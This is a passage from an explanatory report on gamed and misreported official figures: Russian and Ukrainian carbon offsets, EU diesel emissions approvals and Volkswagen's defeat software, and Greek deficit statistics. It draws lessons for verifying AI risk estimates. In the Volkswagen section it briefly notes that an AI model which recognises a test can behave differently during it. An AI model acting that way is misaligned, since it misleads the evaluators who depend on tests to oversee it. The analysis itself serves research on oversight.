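If about three quarters of all credits were not additional, and about 95% came from countries that could expect a large surplus, the scheme may have allowed roughly 600 million tonnes of extra emissions. Companies in the EU carbon market had used more than 560 million credits by April 2015, which the researchers estimate may have weakened the market's target by about 400 million tonnes. That is about a third of the planned cut in the market's emission cap for 2013–2020, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* (2015).

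Leining calls the conclusion about extra emissions "somewhat contestable", because Russia and Ukraine could have sold the same number of surplus allowances or saved them for later, with the same effect on the atmosphere. The treaty allowed both, but large sales were unlikely because demand for allowances was weak. Kollmuss and colleagues also found that over 91% of credits came from countries that probably could not use their surplus in later periods.

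More seriously, the estimate assumes buyers would otherwise have met their targets by cutting emissions at home. Some would probably have bought credits from the Clean Development Mechanism instead, and not all of those represented real cuts either. The 600 million tonnes is therefore a better estimate of the doubtful credits the scheme put into circulation than of the extra gas that reached the atmosphere.

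### How Russian plants earned credits by making more waste

In a companion paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Schneider and Kollmuss studied four plants at two Russian chemical sites, in the Kirov region and in Perm. The plants made a refrigerant and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas. Making the refrigerant creates a waste gas, HFC-23, and some SF6 escapes during manufacture. Both gases warm the climate so strongly that, under the Kyoto rules, destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits and destroying one tonne of SF6 earned 23,900.

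Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, with HFC-23 waste equal to 2% of that amount. It burns the 200 tonnes of waste and earns 2.34 million credits. If the operator runs the process less carefully and the waste rate rises to 4%, the plant burns 400 tonnes and earns 4.68 million credits. At €10 a credit, the operator gains another €23.4 million, far more than the extra burning costs. No HFC-23 escapes in either case, but the extra credits let buyers emit another 2.34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the plant earned those credits by destroying gas it need not have made.

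In 2008 and 2009, two projects that covered three of the plants calculated their credits with a Clean Development Mechanism method that included safeguards against this incentive. In June 2011, when credits still sold for more than €10, revised monitoring plans removed the safeguards retroactively from January 2010. From the second quarter of 2011, the plants' output of both waste gases rose abruptly to unprecedented levels, mostly because they produced more waste per tonne of product rather than more product.

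A third project, for SF6 in Perm, never had such safeguards. Its waste rate was 2% before it could earn credits and later reached 16.9% (Yeo, 2015, *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*). Russia approved it only in 2011 or 2012 but let it claim credits back to 2008. The operator may therefore have reported some of the early figures after learning how much each tonne was worth, and an inflated report would look the same as a real rise in waste.

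Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the plants received 28–33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of the credits for periods without safeguards. Waste rose at all four plants just when producing more of it began to pay, which is strong evidence that the credits caused the increase. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, a reprinted *Nature* report, says that neither site's operator had responded to requests for comment.

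The original plans for the first two projects stated that existing incinerators already destroyed some HFC-23, which reduced the credits that new equipment could earn. In 2011, the revised documents called this inaccurate and stated that nobody had destroyed any before. One auditor, Det Norske Veritas, had confirmed the first version, and another, Bureau Veritas, confirmed the second. If an operator knew that either statement was untrue, it was guilty of false reporting, not just of gaming the method. Russian rules barred changes to a project's core parameters after approval but did not prevent the revisions.

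### What the two tracks show about supervision

The credits appear to make a strong case for outside supervision. Of the six largest project types, Kollmuss and colleagues rated only one highly, the destruction of nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants. It supplied 54% of Track 2 credits but only 3% of Track 1 credits. Types with low or questionable ratings supplied about 80% of Track 1 credits and 3% of Track 2 credits, but they did not rate the types that supplied the remaining 43% of Track 2 credits.

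However, the comparison is weak evidence about what the committee achieved. The sample contained only five Track 2 projects, so the researchers compared the tracks by project type. They counted a nitric acid project as good on either track, whether or not anyone had improved it.

Developers could also choose their track, which could make the committee's review look more effective than it was. For example, if there were 60 sound projects and 40 weak ones, and all the weak ones and 50 of the sound ones chose Track 1, the committee would receive only ten sound projects. Every project it approved would then be sound, even if it approved everything it received. The actual committee reviewed nine of 52 projects and rejected one. It reviewed one of the 129 reports of achieved reductions and accepted them all.

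Track 2's few rejections could mean that supervision worked, if developers of weak projects stayed away because they expected to fail. Experts told the researchers that developers saw Track 1 as less strict, and one developer paid the higher Track 2 fees because Track 1 was losing credibility. But Track 1 was also free until 2011 and cheaper afterwards, and the developers of many early projects avoided Track 2 because of the paperwork. Developers moved 81 projects from Track 2 to Track 1, including 37 in Russia and 28 in Ukraine, and the study does not show how many were moved to avoid scrutiny.

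The auditors' record is similarly ambiguous. Bureau Veritas handled projects that produced 78% of all credits. Of the sampled projects whose plans it had approved, 77% made implausible claims, compared with 12% of those approved by other auditors. Bureau Veritas may have been more lenient, developers with weak projects may have sought it out, or both. Experiments that change how auditors are chosen and paid can separate these explanations better than the records can.

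Germany approved its own projects and was still strict. It used only Track 1, approved 25 projects and rejected 45, and defended one of its refusals in Germany's highest administrative court. The researchers gave a high rating to the project types behind 97% of its credits. Germany did not expect a surplus, so approving weak projects would have left it worse off. Poland did expect one, but 70% of its credits also came from highly rated types. A surplus therefore removes a reason to be strict, but a government that has one can still be strict. Poland had its own rules against crediting existing projects, and EU law limited what it could approve.

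Outside supervision did not always prevent the waste gas problem. Michael Wara, a Stanford researcher, told *Nature* that the same thing had happened in the Clean Development Mechanism, which had international oversight. The mechanism's supervisors later revised the method, whereas the Russian projects dropped the safeguards they already had. The Russian plants are better evidence for specific rules than the comparison between the two tracks is for outside supervision, because the same plants behaved differently once the safeguards were gone.

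Publishing project documents did not do much on its own to prevent doubtful credits. Ukraine disclosed more about its projects than Poland did, yet most of the credits it issued were doubtful. The documents did later help the researchers expose them.

### Replies and consequences

An official at the Ukrainian agency in charge told the researchers that it "did not make a big issue of additionality". Project developers described favouritism and said they had to transfer credits through selected intermediaries, some of which kept up to half. Darby reports in *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* that Zhezherin suspected corruption but said "we don't know for sure". Neither Darby nor Carbon Pulse reported a reply from the Russian or Ukrainian government. A Bureau Veritas spokeswoman told Carbon Pulse that she was not aware of the studies and that the company would aim to respond.

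Others partly defended the scheme. Leining blames the generous Russian and Ukrainian limits more than the trading itself, and points out that every Kyoto country had accepted those limits. In Carbon Pulse's *JI casts a long shadow, but does it have redeemable features?* (2015), Stan Kolar of the Center for Clean Air Policy argued that checking individual projects adds cost and no benefit when all the countries involved have binding limits and no surplus. That is true in principle, but negotiators would have to know in advance that no country will have a surplus, and a recession can create one.

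The EU restricted Russian and Ukrainian credits in 2013, after companies had bought hundreds of millions of them. The price had fallen from over €20 in 2008 to well below €1 by late 2012, partly because so many credits were on the market. Some Ukrainian projects that depended on the income, such as those capturing gas from landfills, were no longer viable, while projects that would have gone ahead anyway could still profit from credits worth a few cents. In 2011, the supervisory committee had recommended a single track with international oversight, but when the studies appeared in 2015, countries were still negotiating the new rules and the scheme was practically dormant.

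## Diesel emissions tests and the national authorities that approved the cars

Before a company can sell a new car model in the European Union, a national authority must certify that a prototype meets the common safety and environmental rules, a process called type approval. In the 2010s, carmakers could choose among 28 of these authorities. All the authorities apply the same tests, and a certificate from any one of them is valid across the EU. Yet many approved diesel cars emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that damages health, when tested outside the laboratory.

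### A market for approvals

The authorities rarely tested cars themselves. They accredited bodies called technical services, which ran or witnessed the tests, often in the carmaker's own laboratory. A European Parliament inquiry found that carmakers could choose their technical service, and that fees were a significant source of income for both the services and the authorities, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). A carmaker could also run the test many times in private before a technical service witnessed it.

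This system rewards lenient authorities. Suppose two authorities each approve 50 models a year for a fee of €100,000 per model. One starts checking cars on the road and rejects one application in five, and each rejection costs the carmaker €10 million in redesign. Applying there now carries an expected extra cost of €2 million, twenty times the fee, while the other authority's certificate allows sales in the same markets without that cost. If every carmaker switches, the strict authority loses €5 million a year in fees. The air in its country gets no cleaner either, because the country still has to admit every car the lenient authority approves.

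Staff of UTAC, the only French technical service, told the inquiry that UTAC would have no customers left if it checked how cars behaved on the road, according to *Type Approval Authorities' EMIS hearings* (2016), a summary of the testimony by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

Carmakers also divided their applications between countries. BMW obtained emissions approvals for some models in Ireland and whole-vehicle approval in Germany. Opel obtained emissions approval for its Zafira in Germany and whole-vehicle approval in the Netherlands, and Mazda used Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. They may have chosen some authorities for their speed rather than their leniency. If every authority made only the minimum checks, as the inquiry found, carmakers had little to gain by looking for a lenient one. Competition between authorities probably did harm by discouraging any of them from being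 the first to become strict.

### Legal flexibilities in the laboratory

Carmakers had three ways to get a better result in the laboratory than on the road, and the law treated them very differently. The mildest was to use the freedom that the test procedure allowed in preparing the car. The New European Driving Cycle, which the EU had used since 1990, took 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres an hour. For the test, some carmakers adjusted the brakes, chose favourable tyres and tyre pressures, or disconnected the alternator.

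These choices mattered most for carbon dioxide, which depends directly on how much fuel a car burns. Between 2001 and 2016, the average official figure for new cars fell 31%, from 170 grams per kilometre to 118. Estimates from drivers' fuel records fell only 9%, from 182 grams to 165. These estimates were 7% above the official figure in 2001 and 40% above it in 2016.

The gap grew almost sixfold in those years, although the driving cycle did not change. An unrealistically gentle test could explain a constant gap, but not this growth. Carmakers had probably become better at preparing cars for the test, and had also adopted technology that saved more fuel in the laboratory than on the road. Many small, lawful advantages added up, as the four favourable inputs did in the fictional AI estimate. This was gaming in the strict sense, and it misled buyers and governments.

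### Emission controls that weakened in the cold

The law is much less clear on emission controls that weaken in certain conditions. Most diesel cars of the period reduced NOx by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine. This lowers the temperature and oxygen level during combustion, so less NOx forms, but the engine burns fuel less efficiently and produces more soot, which can clog valves. Carmakers therefore programmed many cars to recirculate less exhaust in cold weather, at high altitude or when the engine was working hard.

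EU law has banned defeat devices since 2007. It defines a defeat device as a design element that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter in order to alter the emission controls, and that makes them less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The law allows such devices when they are needed to protect the engine from damage or accident, or to operate the car safely. Carmakers relied on this exception, and the national authorities that approved their cars accepted this.

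According to Transport & Environment, national investigations after 2015 found that some cars turned down their emission controls once the air cooled to 17°C, an ordinary temperature in most of Europe, and that others did so at high speed. German officials alleged that some Fiats switched off their controls after 22 minutes, two minutes longer than the test. Turning off the controls may protect a cold engine, but it is hard to see why an engine would need that protection after running for 22 minutes.

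Several governments retested diesel cars after 2015 and found that almost all recent models significantly exceeded the laboratory NOx limit when driven on the road, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. The auditors also give averages for cars built to the Euro 5 standard, compulsory for new cars from 2011, and the Euro 6 standard, compulsory from 2015.

| Standard | Laboratory limit (mg of NOx per km) | Average on the road (mg per km) | Road average divided by limit |
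|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 5 | 180 | about 800 | 4.4 |
| Euro 6, before road tests | 80 | about 450 | 5.6 |

The stricter Euro 6 limit did some good, as road emissions fell by 350 milligrams between Euro 5 and Euro 6 cars. But the average Euro 6 car was further above its limit than the average Euro 5 car had been.

The ratios do not show that carmakers broke the law. Transport & Environment argued that cars had to meet the limits in normal use, because the regulation contains the phrase "normal use". In a large English case about diesel cars, however, the judge recorded that the owners and the carmakers agreed the limits applied only during the test (Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*), so their legal dispute was about the devices.

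### Volkswagen's software and how investigators found it

Volkswagen went well beyond gaming the test. Its engine software detected when a car was being tested and ran the emission controls properly only until the test was over. The company later admitted installing this software in 11 million diesel cars worldwide. Unlike a control that weakens in the cold, the software had no engineering justification. The laboratory results were genuine measurements, but Volkswagen had concealed from regulators why the cars produced them. It pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statement.

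The discovery of the fraud began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on roads in the United States, where the NOx limit was stricter than in Europe. The ICCT was not looking for fraud. In 2013, engineers put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them around California. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US NOx limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could do so.

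After the researchers published their results in 2014, Californian and federal regulators asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions, and the US authorities then withheld approval for the next year's models. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused it of breaking the law. The agency said the cars' emissions on the road were up to 40 times the limit.

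US rules let carmakers test their own cars without an official present, and the EPA then repeats about 15% of the tests, choosing some at random and others by risk. Repeat tests catch invented results and careless work, but they could not catch Volkswagen, whose software recognised both the original test and the repeat and reduced emissions during both. An AI model that recognises a test can likewise behave differently in it. The investigators needed measurements from conditions that the software did not associate with a test.

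European officials had similar measurements earlier. In 2011, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported a significant gap between laboratory and road emissions of NOx, and the Commission began work on a road test. But the gap had several possible causes, most of them legal, and the authorities did not demand that carmakers explain it. US regulators could demand an explanation with far more effect because they could refuse to let Volkswagen sell its new models.

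The penalties also differed between the United States and the EU. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and a civil penalty of $1.45 billion, to modify or remove cars, and to fund environmental projects. By February 2019, no EU member state had imposed a penalty under the type-approval rules. German states collected €1.8 billion from Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi on other grounds. The Dutch consumer authority fined Volkswagen €450,000, the most the law allowed.

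### What the authorities told the European Parliament

In October 2016, members of the inquiry questioned the authorities of Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Before the scandal, none of the four had checked how cars performed on the road. The Italian ministry said that only carmakers did such checks in Italy, and that officials could not legally have tested outside the official procedure. Luxembourg's authority had no laboratory and worked from carmakers' test reports, reviewing 3.5 an hour.

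The authorities had not looked for defeat devices either, although the devices had been banned for nearly ten years. The German authority, the KBA, said it had never heard of such devices before the Volkswagen scandal and would not search for them without evidence that they existed. American regulators had dealt with earlier cases, so the evidence was available to anyone who asked. Dutch officials also said they could not look for something without proof that it existed. They added that they generally trusted carmakers and that the search was not on the political agenda. Luxembourg's officials thought it was up to manufacturers to enforce the ban.

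These answers come from a campaign group that wanted a single EU regulator and chose its examples to support that case. But the Parliament, according to the auditors' summary, was just as critical on the main point and found that the authorities did not check for defeat devices.

The authorities had a partial excuse. The law required a laboratory test and set out in detail how to run it, but it banned defeat devices without prescribing a way to find them. An official with a small budget will naturally do the part of the job that has a procedure. However, another EU rule required authorities to check how the main NOx controls worked at low temperatures, and according to Transport & Environment none did. Such a check might have exposed the temperature-dependent controls years earlier.

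Splitting a car's approval between national authorities also made it easy for them to do nothing after the scandal. Transport & Environment reports that the Opel Zafira emitted more than 11 times the NOx limit. Only the Dutch authority could order a recall, because it had certified the whole vehicle. The Dutch authority said that the German authority had approved the emissions and should report any problem, but it had not contacted the Germans to ask whether there was one.

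National loyalty may also have mattered. German officials raised the suspicions about Fiat, and Italian officials defended the company, saying its cars reduced exhaust recirculation after 22 minutes but did not switch it off. The Italian officials could not explain why the reduction was necessary. The Commission later opened legal proceedings against Italy over its handling of the case. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but both cases fit the expectation that governments examine foreign firms more readily than their own.

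### The reforms and their effect

The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. It takes 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres, reaches higher speeds than the old test and removes some of its flexibilities. The EU also added a NOx test on public roads with portable equipment. The Commission first proposed an initial road limit for diesels of 128 milligrams per kilometre, but this rose during the legislative process to 168, about twice the laboratory limit of 80. The road limit later fell to 114.4, which allows for the lower accuracy of the portable equipment.

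Since May 2016, carmakers have also had to declare every strategy by which their software alters the emission controls. An undeclared strategy is itself a breach, so an official who finds one no longer has to show what the carmaker intended.

Authorities must now test cars that are already in use. France, Spain and Luxembourg, for example, each expected to check about five models a year, with three to ten cars per model. Every member state must also sample cars on its own market, whoever approved them, and must keep this work separate from approvals. The rule requires only one test for every 40,000 cars registered, and only a fifth of those tests have to cover exhaust emissions. In the Netherlands, that would mean testing the emissions of three cars a year.

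The Commission's new powers may matter more. It can test cars itself, suspend or withdraw approvals, order recalls and fine companies up to €30,000 per vehicle. The Joint Research Centre planned to test 40 to 50 models a year, roughly as many as the EPA had averaged between 2009 and 2013. The Commission can fine a company only if no member state has already done so, so a government could protect a manufacturer by imposing a small fine first. Recognised outside groups can run tests too, although the portable equipment costs about €80,000.

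The road test had the clearest early effect. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car from 28 brands had passed it by emitting no more than 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. Earlier Euro 6 cars had averaged about 450 on the road. Carmakers reduced emissions mainly by fitting better equipment, such as systems that inject a urea solution into the exhaust to break down NOx. Those systems already existed, so the old laboratory test had let companies leave them out or use them sparingly.

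The comparison makes the reform look somewhat more effective than it was, because it compares a limit in a known test with an average in varied driving. The road test excludes temperatures below −7°C and aggressive driving, and carmakers could design their cars around those boundaries. It is still much harder to design a car around an hour or more in real traffic than around 20 minutes on rollers.

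Repairs to older cars achieved less. Companies recalled more than ten million vehicles, mostly to update their software. Motoring clubs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland tested nine of these vehicles in a simulated motorway drive and found that NOx had fallen by 25% on average, to about 590 milligrams per kilometre. Nine cars are too few to represent all those recalled, but the auditors found few other public results. Their report was also written before most of the checks on cars in use had begun, so it is not evidence that those checks deter anyone.

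### High figures under the new carbon dioxide test

The new laboratory test gave carmakers a reason to report higher emissions. The EU sets carbon dioxide targets for each carmaker's whole range, and it planned to define the 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 baseline based on the new test. A carmaker with a higher 2021 figure would therefore have easier targets later.

In July 2018, the Commission told the European Parliament and member governments that carmakers might be inflating their emissions figures. It had found that the values manufacturers declared for 114 newly approved vehicles were on average about 4.5% higher than the emissions measured in tests, and 15% higher in the most extreme case. The table applies these percentages to a fictional carmaker whose cars really emit 100 grams per kilometre and which must cut emissions by 30%, the reduction the Commission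 had proposed for 2030.

| Declared starting point (g/km) | Target after a 30% cut (g/km) | Real cut needed (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 100, the measured value | 70 | 30 |
| 104.5 | 73.2 | 26.8 |
| 115 | 80.5 | 19.5 |

An average overstatement would spare the carmaker about a tenth of the required cut, and the most extreme one about a third. Some of the difference may have been innocent, since a cautious manufacturer might declare a value above a single measurement in case later cars perform slightly worse. The Commission did not need to settle this because it proposed to calculate the starting point from measured values, so the declared ones would not affect later targets.

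Australia had gained in the same way from high base-year emissions under the Kyoto Protocol. If states agreed to reduce AI risk by a set percentage, they too would benefit from a high first estimate, and a reviewer who checked only for low estimates would miss the problem.

### The English judgment of July 2026

Courts were still deciding what counts as a defeat device more than ten years after the Volkswagen scandal. On 10 July 2026, Lady Justice Cockerill ruled in the English case in which about 1.6 million car owners are suing a range of manufacturers. The trial concerned 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan between 2012 and 2017. The owners alleged that the vehicles had about 40 different defeat devices. None was the same as Volkswagen's, and around seven were said to detect when a car was being tested.

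The owners argued that between −15°C and 40°C, emission controls should work almost exactly as they do in the test, with very few exceptions. Cockerill thought this would make practically every diesel car of the period illegal. Some manufacturers argued for a reading that would have left them free to do almost anything as long as the car passed the test.

According to the official summary of the High Court's ruling in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the judge defined a defeat device narrowly. It must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better during the test. Showing that the controls work less well on the road is not enough.

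Most of the allegations failed under this definition. The judge found against Mercedes over a device that controlled the engine's coolant temperature, although the owners did not prove that it made the emission controls less effective. They had argued that it kept the engine artificially cool during the test, so that the car recirculated more exhaust than it would on the road. Mercedes removed the device in an update in December 2015. The judge also found against Peugeot-Citroën over a fuel-injection strategy in some Euro 5 cars, and she accepted that this strategy made the emission controls less effective. According to the owners' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), three of the 20 vehicles contained prohibited devices, one from Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën. Ford, Renault and Nissan had none.

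The result depends heavily on the definition. If a higher court preferred a wider definition, the judge would regard temperatures from 3°C to 30°C as normal driving conditions, which include the 17°C at which some cars reduced their controls. Most of the allegations would still fail, often because the owners had not proved any effect on emissions, but each of the lead manufacturers would have at least one prohibited device.

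English and EU law now differ on the same text. The EU's Court of Justice has held that carmakers cannot use the engine-protection exception for a device that operates during most of the year, because that would defeat the purpose of limiting NOx. Cockerill declined to follow this after Brexit. She pointed out that the regulation contains no such condition, and that a real danger to an engine can arise in any month. Her reading of the exception is closer to the wording, and she still limited it to immediate risks. However, her definition of a defeat device excludes most temperature-dependent controls, so the question of whether the engine needed protection never arises for them. The EU court's approach better serves the rule's aim of cleaner air on ordinary days.

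The ruling, which also applies to roughly 800,000 claims against other carmakers, may be overturned, and the owners' lawyers said they might appeal (Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026)). On 8 October, the judge refused them permission to appeal, so they have to ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026)). Mercedes and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were also considering appeals (Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026)). The court scheduled a further trial for October 2026 on the consequences of any breaches. Mercedes has argued that it owes buyers nothing because they lost nothing (Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

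A definition that depends on purpose also takes a lot of work to apply. The hearings ran from October 2025 to March 2026, and the experts' reports filled more than 10,000 pages before appendices. Negotiators who ban "misleading" choices in an AI estimate would face the same difficulty, with less technical evidence. The EU's later requirement to declare every strategy is more practical, because a reviewer can compare a declaration with what the software does.

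### From carmakers to states

Companies programmed these cars, and nothing in the testimony suggests that a national authority knew about Volkswagen's software. The scandal is therefore weak evidence that a government would falsify its own figures, but much stronger evidence that national officials will accept a company's figures without checking them when the company is important to the economy or pays the fees. An AI risk estimate would depend on such officials, because most of the test results would come from developers or models that developers supply.

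The pressure on an AI authority could be weaker or stronger than in the car industry. No agreement yet makes one country's evaluation of an AI model valid in others, so developers cannot shop for a lenient evaluator as carmakers could. They would have good reason to ask for such an agreement, since repeated testing is slow and costly. But a government that estimates its own country's risk has a stake in the result even if it charges no fees. The Dutch authority did nothing in the Zafira case, although it had no large national carmaker to protect.

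States are also harder to penalise than firms. US prosecutors could fine Volkswagen billions of dollars, and regulators could keep its cars off the market. The Commission could only open infringement proceedings against governments, as it did against eight of them. Three had no system of penalties for carmakers, four had not penalised Volkswagen, and Italy had not dealt with the concerns about Fiat. The Commission could open these proceedings only because the governments had already accepted EU law and a court to enforce it, and the states now discussing AI risk have not accepted an equivalent.

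## Greek deficit figures and the European Union's response

In public finance, EU governments have accepted both a common method and penalties for misreporting. Every member state calculates its deficit and debt under the same accounting rules and reports them each spring and autumn to Eurostat, the European Commission's statistical office. The deficit is how much a government's spending exceeds its revenue in a year, and the debt is what it owes in total. The EU limits the deficit to 3% of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output) and the debt to 60%. Governments above the limits come under pressure to cut spending or raise taxes, so they have a reason to understate their figures.

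Greece lowered its reported figures by making a deal with a bank that the rules of the time apparently allowed, and by sending Eurostat numbers that its own officials knew were wrong.

### The 2001 currency swap

Greece had often borrowed in dollars and yen. Governments had to convert such debt into euros at the year-end exchange rate unless they had hedged it, so a stronger dollar increased the reported debt, according to International Business Times' *Goldman Sachs details 2001 Greek derivative trades*. A government can hedge with a currency swap, in which a bank takes over the dollar payments and the government pays the bank in euros. In December 2000 and June 2001, Greece agreed to such swaps with Goldman Sachs, but they were off-market, meaning that they used a historical exchange rate instead of the current one.

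Suppose a government owes $1 billion. A dollar cost €0.90 when the government borrowed the money and costs €1.10 now.

| | Reported debt | Unreported obligation to the bank | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | €1.1 billion | None | €1.1 billion |
| Swap at the current rate | €1.1 billion | None | €1.1 billion |
| Swap at the old rate | €0.9 billion | €0.2 billion | €1.1 billion |

In the last row, the bank takes over payments worth €1.1 billion in return for payments worth €0.9 billion. Under a second contract, the government promises to pay the bank the €200 million difference later, with interest. The bank has in effect lent the government €200 million, but the loan does not appear in the debt figures.

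The second contract in the Greek deal was a long-dated interest-rate swap. Goldman Sachs says the transactions cut Greece's reported debt by €2.367 billion, from 105.3% of GDP to 103.7%. Greece's debt was still far above the 60% limit, but euro members also had to show that their finances were improving. The Nation's *How Goldman Sachs Profited From the Greek Debt Crisis* describes the deal as a secret loan of €2.8 billion at a fictitious exchange rate.

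Goldman and the Greek government maintained that the swaps complied with Eurostat's principles at the time. Gerald Corrigan of Goldman told British MPs in 2010 that the rules had since changed, which suggested to him that the old ones "were more liberal than they could have been" (MercoPress, 2010). If Goldman is right about the rules, the swaps were gaming rather than false reporting.

Eurostat said it learned of the swaps only in early 2010, and it did not settle how to treat them until that September. Central Banking's *Eurostat continues to deny knowledge of Greece-Goldman swaps* points out that a Goldman official had testified to telling Eurostat about the trades, and that *Risk* magazine had described them in 2003. The *Risk* article, *Revealed*, published more than six years before Eurostat acted, put the total value of the swapped debt at about $10 billion and compared the deal with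 one Italy had made in 1997.

### Successive revisions

The swap was small compared with the errors in Greece's deficit figures. In 2004, a newly elected government ordered an audit of the figures, which Eurostat was already questioning. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) gives the figures from before and after the audit.

| Year | Deficit reported in March 2004 (% of GDP) | Deficit reported in September 2004 (% of GDP) | Part of the change due to military spending (percentage points) |
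|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

Greece had reported deficits below the limit in all four years, when the actual deficits were above it. Military equipment explains much of the difference. Greek officials had assured Eurostat that they had full information on deliveries, but the deliveries were confidential and the accounts included only a small part of them. Secrecy therefore kept a large expense out of the estimate, even though the armed forces had no formal exemption.

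A second series of revisions began after the election of October 2009.

| Date | Deficit for 2009 (% of GDP) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 3.7 | Government plan |
| 21 October 2009 | 12.5 | New government's forecast |
| Early 2010 | 12.75 | Estimate in an EU Council decision, published on EUR-Lex |
| April 2010 | 13.6 | First report on the completed year |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | Revised report after a Eurostat visit |

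The best-known revision in the affair, from 3.7% to 12.5%, was between two forecasts for 2009 made before the year had ended, so it does not measure how much Greece had falsified. Eurostat does not check forecasts. The Commission attributed the change to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions. Its findings of misreporting concern earlier years, above all 2008, for which Greece raised its reported deficit from 5.0% of GDP in April 2009 to 7.7% that October.

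### What the Commission found

The October revisions added €6.3 billion to the 2008 deficit. The Commission classed several of the corrected errors as deliberate misreporting. Greece's General Accounting Office, part of the finance ministry, had calculated an adjustment of €495 million for interest but passed on only €45 million. It also counted as revenue €300 million transferred between government accounts and €210 million from cancelling swaps. There is evidence that the office knew the right correction for the swaps in April 2009 but did not make it until October. These three errors total €960 million, or 0.4% of GDP. The statistics office also left out about €1 billion of the €3.3 billion in unpaid hospital bills that its own survey had found for 2005–2008.

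Other errors were probably honest. Statisticians had to guess the tax revenue for the first two months of 2009, which the method assigns to 2008, and were too optimistic. That contributed to an overestimate of €650 million.

Political interference also raised the figures. The largest item in the October revision was €2.5 billion for hospital debts, about 40% of the total. The new government's finance ministry ordered the statistics office to include it, over the office's objections and without evidence that the whole sum belonged in 2008. The head of the statistics office told Eurostat that the accounting office had first supplied figures that implied a deficit of 6.7%. Officials told him to wait for a meeting with the minister, and later to send new figures despite his objections. The new figures put the deficit at 7.7%, and the hospital debts are about large enough to explain the difference.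 The Commission does not discuss motives, but a new government benefits if more of the deficit is recorded in its predecessor's years.

Eurostat had monitored Greece more closely than any other country. Since 2004 it had visited ten times and publicly questioned the data five times, yet in April 2009 it accepted the 5.0% deficit figure. When it asked about the hospital debts that spring, the Greek authorities sent official health ministry documents certifying the amounts. The Commission concluded that even full compliance with the agreed improvements to Greek methods would not have prevented the misreporting in 2009.

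Member governments were partly to blame for Eurostat's weakness. After the 2004 revisions, the Commission proposed regular monitoring visits to every country and a general duty to hand over information, which would have given Eurostat powers similar to an auditor's. The governments allowed special visits only in cases of substantial risk, confined them to statistical matters and left out the general duty. The rules relied on good-faith cooperation and did not provide for fraud.

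### Signs of wider use

The Commission described the Greek events as a country-specific problem. That may be true of outright false reporting, but economists had already found evidence that other governments exploited the method.

Debt should normally rise each year by the amount of the deficit. If a government reports a deficit of €3 billion and its debt rises by €5 billion, economists call the remaining €2 billion a stock-flow adjustment. Some adjustments have legitimate causes, such as a change in the exchange rate or a loan taken out to build up cash, but others conceal spending. A government that pays €2 billion to cover a railway's losses should count the payment in its deficit, but it can try to record the payment as a purchase of shares, which adds to the debt but not the deficit. Greek officials treated payments to an unprofitable tram company this way until Eurostat discovered it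 in November 2009.

von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, tested whether the deficit limit encouraged this, using the deficits and debts of fifteen EU countries. If all the adjustments were innocent, they should have no systematic connection with the limit. Instead, the rules led governments to substitute stock-flow adjustments for deficits. The substitution was especially strong for the part of a deficit that a recession causes, when cutting spending or raising taxes is most painful.

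A pattern across countries cannot show which transactions were disguised spending. Recessions also lead governments to make genuine loans and buy shares in struggling firms, which could explain some of the link. But the result fits the incentives well, and it supports the claim by Goldman Sachs and its executives that Greece was not unusual in managing its figures. Von Hagen and Wolff could detect the substitution only because governments report two quantities that ought to match. An AI risk estimate would have no second figure to check it against unless negotiators designed one.

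### Audit powers and fines

In July 2010, the member governments gave Eurostat most of the powers they had refused it five years earlier. During a special visit, its staff can now examine the accounts of ministries, regions, local authorities and social security funds. Greece sent its revised figures on 10 November 2010 after one such visit, according to a European Parliament summary.

Since 2011, the Council, which represents the member governments, has also been able to fine a euro country up to 0.2% of its GDP for misrepresenting its deficit or debt intentionally or through serious negligence. It fined Spain in 2015 because the region of Valencia had failed to record health spending, and Austria in 2018 because the state of Salzburg had left debts out of its accounts. In both cases it found serious negligence rather than intent.

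| | Spain (Valencia) | Austria (Salzburg) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | €18.93 million | €26.82 million |
| GDP in the year before the fine | About €1,040 billion | About €370 billion |
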